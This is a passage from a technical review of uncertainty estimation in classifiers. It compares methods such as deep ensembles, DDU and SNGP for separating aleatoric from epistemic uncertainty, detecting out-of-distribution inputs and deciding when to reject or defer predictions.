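Some of this correlation follows from the softmax. Suppose two networks disagree slightly about the gap between the logits for "1" and "7", with each gap 0.5 away from the average:

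| Average logit gap | Predictions for the first class | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.663 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.99 and 0.97 | 0.096 | 0.002 |

The logits vary equally across the networks in both rows, but mutual information is about 14 times as high for the ambiguous image. The softmax is steepest near an even split between classes, so the same variation in logits changes the probabilities more there. Mutual information therefore rises with ambiguity even if epistemic uncertainty about the image is no higher.

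Good estimates could also be highly correlated if the model knew least about ambiguous images. The study found that ImageNet does contain relatively few ambiguous images, so the model has less evidence about them. The researchers estimated how much correlation this makes inevitable by correlating the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found at most 0.45. This figure is probably too low, because noise in the annotators' labels weakens any correlation with them, but it is far below 0.78.

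The same study also tested which methods suit which task:

| Task on ImageNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance best, DDU worst (AUROC 0.675) |
| Predicting how much annotators disagree | Nearly all methods alike, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Predicting which answers are wrong | Evidential deep learning and posterior networks best |
| Declining uncertain images | Nearly all methods alike |
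| Matching confidence to accuracy | Laplace and temperature scaling among the best |

The evidential methods' uncertainty scores identified errors well, but these methods also made more errors than the others. They therefore did worse on tests that set aside uncertain images and measure accuracy on the rest. Their advantage in identifying errors disappeared among models with similar accuracy.

The researchers tried up to fourteen ways of turning each method's output into a score. The score that best detected corrupted images was often not a measure of disagreement. The shallow ensemble, whose members share most of their layers, was the best second-order method on this task when the researchers could choose any score. It did no better than a single ordinary network when they used mutual information.

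They suggest taking the two estimates from separate methods instead. The Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to the annotators' disagreement, and its rank correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. This supports the basic design of DDU, which also pairs a feature density with softmax entropy, even though DDU did badly here. But each score must also do well at its own task, since even a random number would be uncorrelated with entropy.

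Two tests from the 2026 probly benchmark approach separation from other directions. The first is active learning, where epistemic uncertainty should show which examples are worth labelling. Hofman and colleagues used synthetic tabular data with five classes, started with 100 labelled examples and added the 100 with the highest scores in each of 15 rounds. The table shows the average test accuracy over the rounds:

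| Method | Chosen by epistemic uncertainty | Chosen by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.857 |
| Dropout | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Laplace | 0.574 | 0.800 |

An ordinary network with randomly chosen examples reached 0.875, better than all of these. Total uncertainty did better than epistemic uncertainty for each method, contrary to the usual argument. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the class boundaries, where new labels help most. They also note that poor epistemic estimates may be the cause, and that the argument for using epistemic uncertainty may still be sound. Picking the top 100 at once may add to the problem, because those examples can be very similar to each other. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's accuracy was 0.843 with either score.

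The second test measures how often a credal set contains the true label probabilities, as it is meant to. Hofman and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the votes of several annotators per image. On a three-class dataset of microscope images of mouse bone, the credal wrapper's intervals contained the annotators' distribution for only 2.9% of images. The relative-likelihood method's intervals contained it for 83% of a small set of MRI scans, but they were 0.67 wide on average, so they ruled out little.

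The test is strict because each bone image has only about 15 votes, so even exactly correct probabilities could differ from the observed shares by chance. Still, 2.9% is low enough to suggest that the intervals are much too narrow. The wrapper's success at detection shows that interval widths can rank images usefully even when the intervals don't contain the truth.

Separation can also succeed, as it did for Toure and Stephens when every layer of the network was Bayesian. Hofman and colleagues separated the two uncertainties cleanly in a stream of simulated loan applications, using a forest of ten decision trees that kept learning as applications arrived. When the applicants suddenly changed from older people with high salaries to younger people with lower ones, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and fell again as the forest learned, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. When the same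 change happened gradually, epistemic uncertainty barely moved, so monitoring it would have missed a slow shift.

### Predicting errors under gradual shift

A detector flags inputs from another distribution, but many real changes are gradual. As rain gets heavier, for example, a driving system needs to identify which of its predictions are becoming wrong. Postels and colleagues tested this ability on photographs and street scenes, using the same kind of calibration test they ran on rotated digits.

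For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes. One set of scenes came from Cityscapes, a collection of real photographs, with the same corruptions added. The other came from CARLA, a driving simulator. The CARLA networks trained on midday scenes, and the test lowered the sun step by step to just below the horizon and added increasingly heavy rain. The AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from right ones were:

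| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
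| Posterior network | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |

Ensembles and dropout beat all the single-pass methods on the three corrupted datasets. DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100 or on the street scenes. Postels and colleagues' claim that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy is true on the corrupted datasets but not in the simulator, where SNGP was marginally worse than softmax entropy and dropout was worse than both. Softmax entropy also scored highest there on the measure they used for the rotated digits, with 0.818 against 0.813 for SNGP and 0.812 for the ensemble.

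The methods that fit a density to the features did worst overall, and DDU did worse than chance in the simulator. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. For example, a road at night may look very different from the training images but still be easy to recognize, while a familiar-looking patch at the edge of a pavement may be hard to label.

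This is a fair criticism of feature density as a general warning signal, but the test used only DDU's density, not the softmax entropy that DDU uses for ambiguous inputs. Postels and colleagues also had to extend DDU to street scenes by fitting separate Gaussians at each location in the feature map, which could explain some of the failure.

Dataset size also seems to matter. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, dropout predicted its own errors on ImageNet almost equally well as corruption reduced accuracy to below 25%, and almost all the other methods behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, error prediction worsened as accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's variety makes the estimates more robust.

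### Why the rankings conflict

Several studies have tested the same methods with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, but their AUROCs still differ:

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Mukhoti and colleagues | Postels and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.893 | 0.894 | – | 0.872 |
| DUQ | – | 0.859 | – | 0.857 |
| SNGP | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.861 | 0.847 |
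| DDU | – | 0.913 | 0.638 | 0.899 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.914 | 0.913 | 0.758 | 0.901 |

Part of the difference comes from the weaker network that Postels and colleagues used. It lowered AUROC for both the ensemble and DDU, but DDU's fell more, probably because its score depends entirely on a density fitted to the network's poor features.

SNGP does better than the ordinary network in the first two columns and worse in the last. Liu and colleagues scored images by the maximum softmax probability, which reflects total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 samples of the logits and used mutual information. This measure excludes aleatoric uncertainty, so it tends to detect out-of-distribution inputs less well on datasets with few ambiguous images, such as CIFAR-10.

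Unlike Dirty-MNIST, none of the three large benchmarks adds ambiguous images to the in-distribution data in its detection test. They therefore favour scores that mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and cannot show how often a detector flags an ambiguous in-distribution image as out-of-distribution.

The choice of OOD set can reverse a ranking of methods even when the network and the score stay the same. In the probly benchmark, DDU beats the single network on far-OOD images from ImageNet, 0.798 to 0.779, but loses by almost 0.1 on near-OOD images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* used corrupted ImageNet photographs as its OOD set. These still show familiar classes, so detecting them is weak evidence that a method can detect new kinds of object. Results on small images are also a poor guide to results on ImageNet. On nine of that study's thirteen tasks, the methods' rankings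 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less.

Tuning also affects how the methods rank. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first in the corruption test after training on corruptions of the same severity, but it lost its advantage at the next severity level. Hofman and colleagues mostly kept the settings from the original papers, which can put a method at a disadvantage on a new network. Decalibration, the single-network credal method, came close to the ensembles on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was only 0.616 in the probly benchmark. Hofman and Löhr worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the low score.

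## Whether unfamiliarity and epistemic uncertainty are the same quantity

Researchers who judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect OOD inputs assume that one score can be ideal for both estimation and detection. This assumption may be wrong, which would be another reason the benchmarks disagree. Working out the ideal score for each task can test the assumption without training a network.

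### Two ideal scores

Suppose we know the density of ID inputs, $p_{\text{id}}$, and the density of the OOD inputs that will turn up, $p_{\text{ood}}$. The best OOD score is then their ratio:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio catches the largest possible share of OOD inputs for any given false-alarm rate, so no other score has a higher AUROC. Flagging a type of input adds detections in proportion to $p_{\text{ood}}$ and false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{id}}$, so flagging the inputs with the highest ratio first gives the most detections per false alarm.

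Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that this density ratio does not involve labels. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the error in the predicted label probabilities. They measure this error by the regret, which is the excess expected loss over the best possible predictor. Under the logarithmic loss, the regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities to the predicted ones. The standard epistemic measure, mutual information, is the Bayesian expected value of this regret, so it estimates the regret and not the density ratio.

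Here is an example where the two come apart. In a training set of digits, 1% are in blue ink and the rest in black. The OOD digits come from an office where 99% are in blue ink, and nothing else differs. The density ratio is then 99 for every blue digit and about 0.01 for every black one. The last two columns are in nats:

| Image | Density ratio | True probabilities | Predicted probabilities | Aleatoric | Regret |
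|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue 7 | 99 | 7: 1.00 | 7: 0.99 | 0 | 0.010 |
| black 4 with an open top | 0.01 | 4: 0.80, 9: 0.20 | 4: 0.50, 9: 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| black smudge | 0.01 | 1: 0.50, 7: 0.50 | 1: 0.50, 7: 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |

The network predicts the blue 7 well even though it is rare, because the prediction depends on the digit's shape and not its ink color. The 4 is common, but the network predicts it badly, perhaps because it is too small to learn the detail that distinguishes the 4 from a 9. An ideal OOD detector would therefore flag the blue 7 first, while an ideal epistemic score would flag the 4 first. Total uncertainty is 0.693 for both the 4 and the smudge, so it doesn't distinguish the poor prediction for the 4 from the sound one for the smudge.

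### Which predictions to reject

Paplhám and colleagues also ask which inputs a system should decline to answer. Let $A^*(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible predictor at an input, and $E^*(x)$ the regret of the actual one. The system has to keep both its average loss and its average regret below set limits, while answering as many inputs as possible. They prove that the best rule accepts an input when

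$$(1-\lambda)\,A^*(x) + \lambda\,E^*(x) \le \tau, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The theorem assumes that the average loss and regret are finite and that the weighted sum has a continuous distribution.

The weights follow from treating each limit as a price. If accepting an input costs $a$ per unit of loss and $b$ per unit of regret, the total cost is

$$a(A^* + E^*) + bE^* = aA^* + (a+b)E^*$$

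so regret never counts for less than noise. If only the limit on the loss matters, $b$ is zero and the two parts count equally, which means rejecting by total uncertainty. If only the limit on the regret matters, $a$ is zero and the noise drops out. In the table, the 4 and the smudge tie at $\lambda = 1/2$, and any higher $\lambda$ rejects the 4 first. The density ratio does not appear at any $\lambda$.

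### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

Measuring regret requires the true label probabilities, which datasets with one label per image do not contain. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, and treated each label's share of the votes as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. DCIC is a collection of eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several guesses of the person's age.

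They tested fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, dropout, SNGP, DDU, evidential networks and posterior networks. For each method they sorted the test images by its epistemic estimate, accepted a growing share of them from the most certain upwards, and averaged the regret of the accepted images over all shares. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 a random one. They then ranked the methods and compared this ranking with the rankings from other tasks. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

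| Regret ranking compared with | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same ranking from another training seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| near-OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| far-OOD detection | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| rejecting inputs to reduce total loss | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

DCIC has only one kind of OOD test, which takes its unfamiliar images from the other datasets in the collection. Its medians exclude three datasets on which the regret ranking was unstable.

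On CIFAR-10H, how well a method detects OOD images barely predicts how well it identifies regret. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain this, since two seeds gave nearly the same regret ranking. The methods also ranked similarly on near-OOD and far-OOD detection, with a correlation of 0.92.

These figures are imprecise, however. With fourteen methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.54 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, so 0.18 is compatible with moderate agreement. The CIFAR-10H figures also depend on the loss. They use the logarithmic loss, and with the Brier or zero-one loss the correlations with OOD detection were between 0.22 and 0.53. Agreement is higher still on APPA-REAL, where every method trained only an output layer on the same frozen features. This may have removed some of the differences between methods that made the rankings diverge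 on CIFAR-10H.

These tests also measure regret only on familiar images. They show that a method can be good at finding bad predictions among photographs of cats and trucks but poor at spotting house numbers. They do not show that predictions on unfamiliar inputs have low regret. Nobody could measure the regret for a shoe, since it has no true digit probabilities.

In another test using the annotators' votes, Paplhám and colleagues chose which images to label next by their true regret. On DCIC, this worked about as well as choosing at random or worse, and choosing by the entropy of the same network's prediction generally worked better. An image with high regret can be so unusual that labelling it improves few other predictions. So even a perfect epistemic score, one equal to the true regret, would do badly on active learning, a common test of epistemic scores.

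### When the true parts move together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* treated a high correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates as a sign that the method had failed to separate them. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can also be correlated. The correlation between the true values was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, close to the 0.93 or more that the earlier study found for most methods' estimates on CIFAR-10, but at most 0.62 on DCIC.

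The cause is partly that a network trained on one label per image tends to be confident even when annotators are split. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.99 for a smudge that is equally likely to be a 7 or one other digit, the regret is 1.61 nats, so the most ambiguous images also have the worst predictions. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on all the annotators' votes instead, regret's median share of the total loss on DCIC fell from 0.59 to 0.37, and the correlation between regret and total loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

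This is a good objection to using the correlation alone as a test, but it does not show that the methods work. On two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, the true loss and the true regret rank the images clearly differently, so separate estimates could have helped. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret, where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. Combining a method's two estimates reduced this shortfall by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6 compared with using the better estimate alone, leaving it at 0.40 and 0.28.

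Regret also includes errors that comparing models cannot reveal. If every member of an ensemble is too small to tell the open-topped 4 from a 9, they all predict an even split. The ensemble then reports an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0, when the true values are 0.500 and 0.193. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue more generally that bias shared by all the models inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks the epistemic one.

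### What a classifier has no reason to learn

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining OOD detection methods. Uncertainty scores measure doubt about which familiar label fits, and feature scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from another distribution. Li and colleagues think this mismatch has no easy fix, partly because classifiers aren't trained to avoid feature collapse.

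Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. To find out how much of this problem remains in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet and OOD images, an advantage no real detector could have. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups on the harder OOD sets. With the largest network they tried, pretrained on images from across the internet, its AUROC on near-OOD images was below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible. That is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, but the error does suggest that the features lack some of the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

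Even when the features contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, it must be separated from hundreds of other feature directions. Li and colleagues selected the directions that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. The selection did not transfer to other OOD sets, and with one vision transformer, the best 32 directions for one set worsened detection on two others.

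Uncertainty scores were high for some familiar images and low for many unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and networks are rightly uncertain about them. Scores based on the logits separated these familiar images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, an average of more than 60% of OOD images also received scores certain enough to pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

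One of their language tests is harder to count as a failure. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it on SNLI, a dataset from another source. Over 95% of the SNLI examples passed as familiar. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so many of the confident predictions may have been correct, like the prediction for the blue 7. A user who only cares about wrong answers would not want all of these examples flagged.

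Modelling the ID density alone does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Suppose a detector flags points with low density under a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. With the correct value, $\mu = 0$, it ranks points by their distance from zero, and the AUROC is 0.855. As $\mu$ moves towards minus infinity, the detector comes to rank points by their value, as the density ratio does, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. This ranking is ideal even though the model fits the ID data extremely badly. They saw something similar with Gaussians fitted to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, the fit to the ID data got worse and detection steadily improved.

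These arguments are a convincing account of why detectors make mistakes, but a weaker case for abandoning them. Computing the ideal ratio requires knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, and a user who knew that could train a classifier to recognize them. Everyone else needs a substitute, which can still be useful even if it is imperfect, as deep ensembles were on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

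### More data and less epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues make a separate argument that epistemic uncertainty cannot be what identifies unfamiliar inputs. It vanishes as in-distribution data accumulate and a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they kept the features of a trained network fixed and fitted a Bayesian output layer to three classes. As they used more data, the layer's uncertainty became worse at detecting OOD images, until it did hardly better than a layer with a single set of weights.

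The argument depends on the model. With a linear output layer, as with SNGP's random waves, enough varied training data determine all the weights and therefore the prediction for a shoe. A Gaussian process with an exact radial kernel, however, stays uncertain far from the data. So a model becomes certain about unfamiliar inputs only if its assumptions make familiar inputs informative about them.

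In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which the training data carry no information about the outcome to be predicted. In terms of coins, a silver coin is known to be fair, and someone tosses it as often as they like. A copper coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and nobody has tossed it. The training data are the silver coin's tosses, and the task is to predict a toss of the copper coin.

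The uncertainty about the copper coin is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Knowing what is on its sides would remove all of this uncertainty, so all of it is mutual information and the aleatoric part is zero. A single copper toss would also remove it, but even a million more silver tosses would not reduce it.

This causes trouble for the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. If "more data" means more of the training data, the uncertainty about the copper coin is not epistemic, so it has to be aleatoric. The standard measure puts the aleatoric part at zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure, and proposes three categories:

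- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows all the hidden facts, such as the next toss of the silver coin.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source, such as the bias of an unfamiliar coin that someone keeps tossing.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source, such as the sides of the copper coin.

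The contradiction holds fully only if the two sources are completely separate. Young shows that if even a tiny share of the training data are copper tosses, the uncertainty eventually goes to zero and the usual definition holds again, though this may take a very long time. If the copper coin lands on its favoured side only 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats. If one training toss in 1,000 is copper, Young's bound implies that on average at least a quarter of that uncertainty remains after 781 tosses. So with a fixed dataset, a very rare kind of input is much like an absent one.

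Young also claims that more familiar data can raise the epistemic term for an unfamiliar input. In one experiment with Gaussian processes, it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 points. The only hidden fact in that experiment was how strongly the function varies outside the training region, so uncertainty about the function itself counted as aleatoric, even though data can reduce it. Extra data never raise the total uncertainty on average, so the epistemic term can rise only if the aleatoric term falls by at least as much. Some of the uncertainty therefore moves from the aleatoric term to the epistemic term, and the prediction doesn't get worse.

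### Two theorems on ensembles

The other half of Young's paper is about ensemble disagreement, which is meant to estimate the epistemic term. Two theorems describe training procedures for which ensemble disagreement fails to estimate that term.

In the collapse theorem, disagreement goes to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays where it was. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The network can represent the ideal Bayesian prediction, and this prediction alone minimizes the expected loss.
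2. With enough training, every random seed leads to that prediction.
3. The measure of disagreement is bounded and continuous, and it is zero when all members agree.

For the copper coin, the ideal prediction is an even split, so all well-trained ensemble members predict that and don't disagree. For the version with a 90% bias, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, although the correct value was 0.368 throughout.

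These assumptions suit networks that train on many different tasks, where the copper coin appears repeatedly with different sides and the network learns to hedge by minimizing the loss. An ordinary digit classifier trains only once, on digits. No term in its loss depends on its prediction for a shoe, so the loss has no unique minimizer there and the theorem does not apply.

The inflation theorem is closer to an ordinary ensemble. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples, noise-free labels and gradient descent from random starting weights with standard deviation $\alpha$. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs lie. In all other directions the random starting values survive. The variance of the ensemble's prediction at an input $x$ is therefore

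$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ at right angles to every training input. If all training inputs lie along the first axis, the input (2, 3) has a perpendicular part of length 3, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the variance is 0.09. A Bayesian whose prior on the weights has standard deviation $\tau$ gets $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$ instead, which is 9 for $\tau = 1$. The ensemble is wrong by a factor of 100 because of a setting that the user chose for other reasons.

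Young reads this as proof that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty. The formula supports a much more favorable reading for OOD detection. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so although the size of the disagreement means little in this model, the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian would. That ranking also measures a kind of unfamiliarity, namely how far an input extends in directions the training data doesn't cover.

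### What "reducible" has to mean

One reply to Young is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some possible data. A copper toss would reduce the uncertainty about the copper coin, so that uncertainty is epistemic and there is no contradiction. Young anticipates this reply and says it concedes the main point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one may collect. Young adds that researchers rely on the narrower meaning in practice, whatever definition they state in print. For example, Kendall and Gal validated their estimate by showing that it falls as the training set grows.

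The narrower meaning is still in use. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, suggests that epistemic uncertainty could be defined as the part that more samples can reduce. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) is more careful and guarantees the reduction only with infinite data that cover the input space well enough and a learner with enough capacity. That guarantee does not apply to Young's example, because tosses of the silver coin do not cover the copper coin.

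Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, had already made the dependence on the data explicit. They define the reducible part of the uncertainty as the average amount that would disappear with unlimited new data collected under a given policy. Tossing only the silver coin leaves the uncertainty about the copper coin unchanged, while a policy that includes the copper coin reduces it to zero. Young's third category is the difference between the reductions under these two policies. Young adds the proof that the common definition and the common measure conflict, but the earlier paper had already provided the repair.

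### Definitions that start from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues would prefer to drop the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They identify several distinct quantities that researchers call "epistemic" or "aleatoric", and think two terms cannot cover them all. They instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss someone should expect from the best available action, given their beliefs. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss.

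On this view, mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and the estimate is often poor because it relies on the model's own predictions of those data. In simulations with simple Bayesian models, it was better at predicting how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. That could explain why mutual information is useful for choosing which examples to label, even when it is a poor estimate of what unlimited data would remove.

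Under this approach, when the decision is whether to flag an input as out-of-distribution, the relevant unknown is the input's origin. Beliefs about the label don't determine beliefs about the origin, so no component of label uncertainty is by definition the right score. Aldoma and colleagues call for a separate model of the inputs for much the same reason. Experiments are needed to determine whether an epistemic score works as a substitute.

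Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, also derive the measures from a loss, but they keep the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They consider the loss that the true probabilities would incur if the labels came from the model. The average of this loss over the possible models equals the usual aleatoric and epistemic terms plus a bias term, which compares the average prediction with the truth. The bias term captures the shared mistake about the open-topped 4, and a model cannot compute it from its own predictions. Alamri and colleagues also cite a 2026 defence of the split by Sale and colleagues, who attribute its problems to the current mathematics rather than to the distinction itself.

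### When one can stand in for the other

An epistemic score detects unfamiliar inputs when the model allows for the possibility that labels in the new region depend on something it has not learned. In the coin example, the mutual information for a Bayesian is 0 for a silver toss and 0.693 for a copper one, so it separates the familiar coin from the unfamiliar one perfectly. If the Bayesian knew that the copper coin was fair, the mutual information would be 0 for both, even though nobody had ever tossed the copper coin.

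Unfamiliarity can also serve as a proxy for regret when the labels depend on whatever has changed. In the first example, the digit did not depend on ink color, so the density ratio flagged predictions that were fine. Suppose instead that people in the other office write their 1s with a long upstroke, so that 80% of the blue digits that look like a 7 are really a 1. The network still gives "7" a probability of 0.99, so the regret is now about 3.2 nats, while the density ratio is as high as before. If the features do not encode ink color, neither an ensemble nor a feature density can detect the error.

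A user can sometimes tell in advance which case applies. Li and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the label intact, such as noise or a different hospital's scanner, from inputs that belong to new classes. They argue that a network should usually learn to handle the first kind rather than flag it, and that training the network to be uncertain about outliers can interfere with this. In their test on CIFAR-10, such training improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

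## Turning the two scores into a decision

A system that may receive a clear 7, a smudge or a shoe needs to be able to act on its prediction, report that the input is ambiguous, or refuse to classify it. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a two-step rule for choosing among these actions in DDU.

### Density first, then entropy

The system flags an input as OOD if its feature density is below a threshold. Otherwise it predicts a label unless the softmax entropy is high, in which case it defers by reporting the plausible labels or asking a person.

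Checking density before entropy flags a shoe as out-of-distribution whether its entropy is low or high. A system that checked entropy first would accept a shoe confidently classified as "7" and report a higher-entropy shoe as "1 or 7".

Anyone copying the published pseudocode should check the direction of the comparison. The algorithm flags inputs with low density, but the code listing beside it flags inputs whose log density is above the threshold, which would reject the digits and keep the shoes.

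The entropy threshold depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with asking a person. If a wrong label is ten times as bad, the system should ask whenever its highest probability is below 0.9. With two plausible labels, that corresponds to an entropy above 0.47 bits. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

### One combined score

If the system only has to accept or reject, adding the two scores and using one threshold is better than the two-step rule. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) shows that the best rule for rejecting both uncertain and OOD inputs uses a linear combination of the expected loss and the density ratio. The theorem on the best weighted score has the same form, with regret in place of the density ratio. The two-step rule can't trade one score against the other, so it accepts an input that barely passes both checks and rejects one that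 is perfectly clear but has a density just below the threshold.

A single sum is not enough when different kinds of doubt call for different actions. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, consider a cheap model that can predict, pass the input to an expert for a fee, or abstain at a fixed cost. Predicting costs the unavoidable loss plus the regret. The expert, who is assumed to know the true label probabilities, costs the unavoidable loss plus the fee. With a fee of 0.1 and an abstention cost of 0.65, the earlier examples of the open-topped 4, the smudge and the blue 7 have these costs in nats:

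| Image | Unavoidable loss | Regret | Predict | Ask the expert | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black 4 with an open top | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 | **0.600** | 0.650 |
| black smudge | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.793 | **0.650** |
| blue 7 | 0 | 0.010 | **0.010** | 0.100 | 0.650 |

A rule based on total uncertainty must treat the 4 and the smudge alike, but the expert can help only with the 4.

The example uses true values, but a real system has only estimates. Peale and colleagues found that their method offers little over simpler ones when the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated, as their estimates were in the large benchmarks. The method also needs several labels per input to calibrate the estimates. The framework doesn't cover the shoe, which has no true digit probabilities.

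Kumar and colleagues' video system switches to a larger network when epistemic uncertainty is high, but only if aleatoric uncertainty is low, because more computation cannot recover details that a blurred image lacks. They report that this cut computation on MOT17 by about 60% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The reduction was 13.6 percentage points larger than with total uncertainty.

A learned combination can also work well. In *CRC-Router*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to estimate the chance that a prediction about a chest X-ray is wrong. The inputs are the predicted probability, three uncertainty measures from five classifiers, and a Mahalanobis distance based on brightness and texture. The researchers used labelled X-rays to set a separate threshold for each of 14 findings, aiming to keep the share of cases that are both accepted and wrong below 5%. For infiltration,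 that share was 21.9% when the system accepted everything, 7.4% with a threshold on confidence and 3.5% with the learned score.

Both methods accepted about 91% of predictions on average across findings, but they distributed the rejections differently. The learned router apparently rejected almost nothing for edema, where the error rate was already 2.8%, which left more rejections for difficult findings. Part of its advantage may come from the separate thresholds rather than the combined score. Its 5% limit also depends on new X-rays coming from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it does not cover OOD inputs.

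### Setting the density threshold

A user can set the density threshold without any OOD examples. The method is to set aside $N$ familiar inputs, score them so that higher means less familiar, and sort the scores. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the standard choice, which is the $k$-th smallest score with

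$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

With 1,000 held-out digits and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 951st-lowest score. A new digit from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible positions among the held-out scores. Fifty of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%. *iDECODe* (2022) states the same kind of bound for its own detector.

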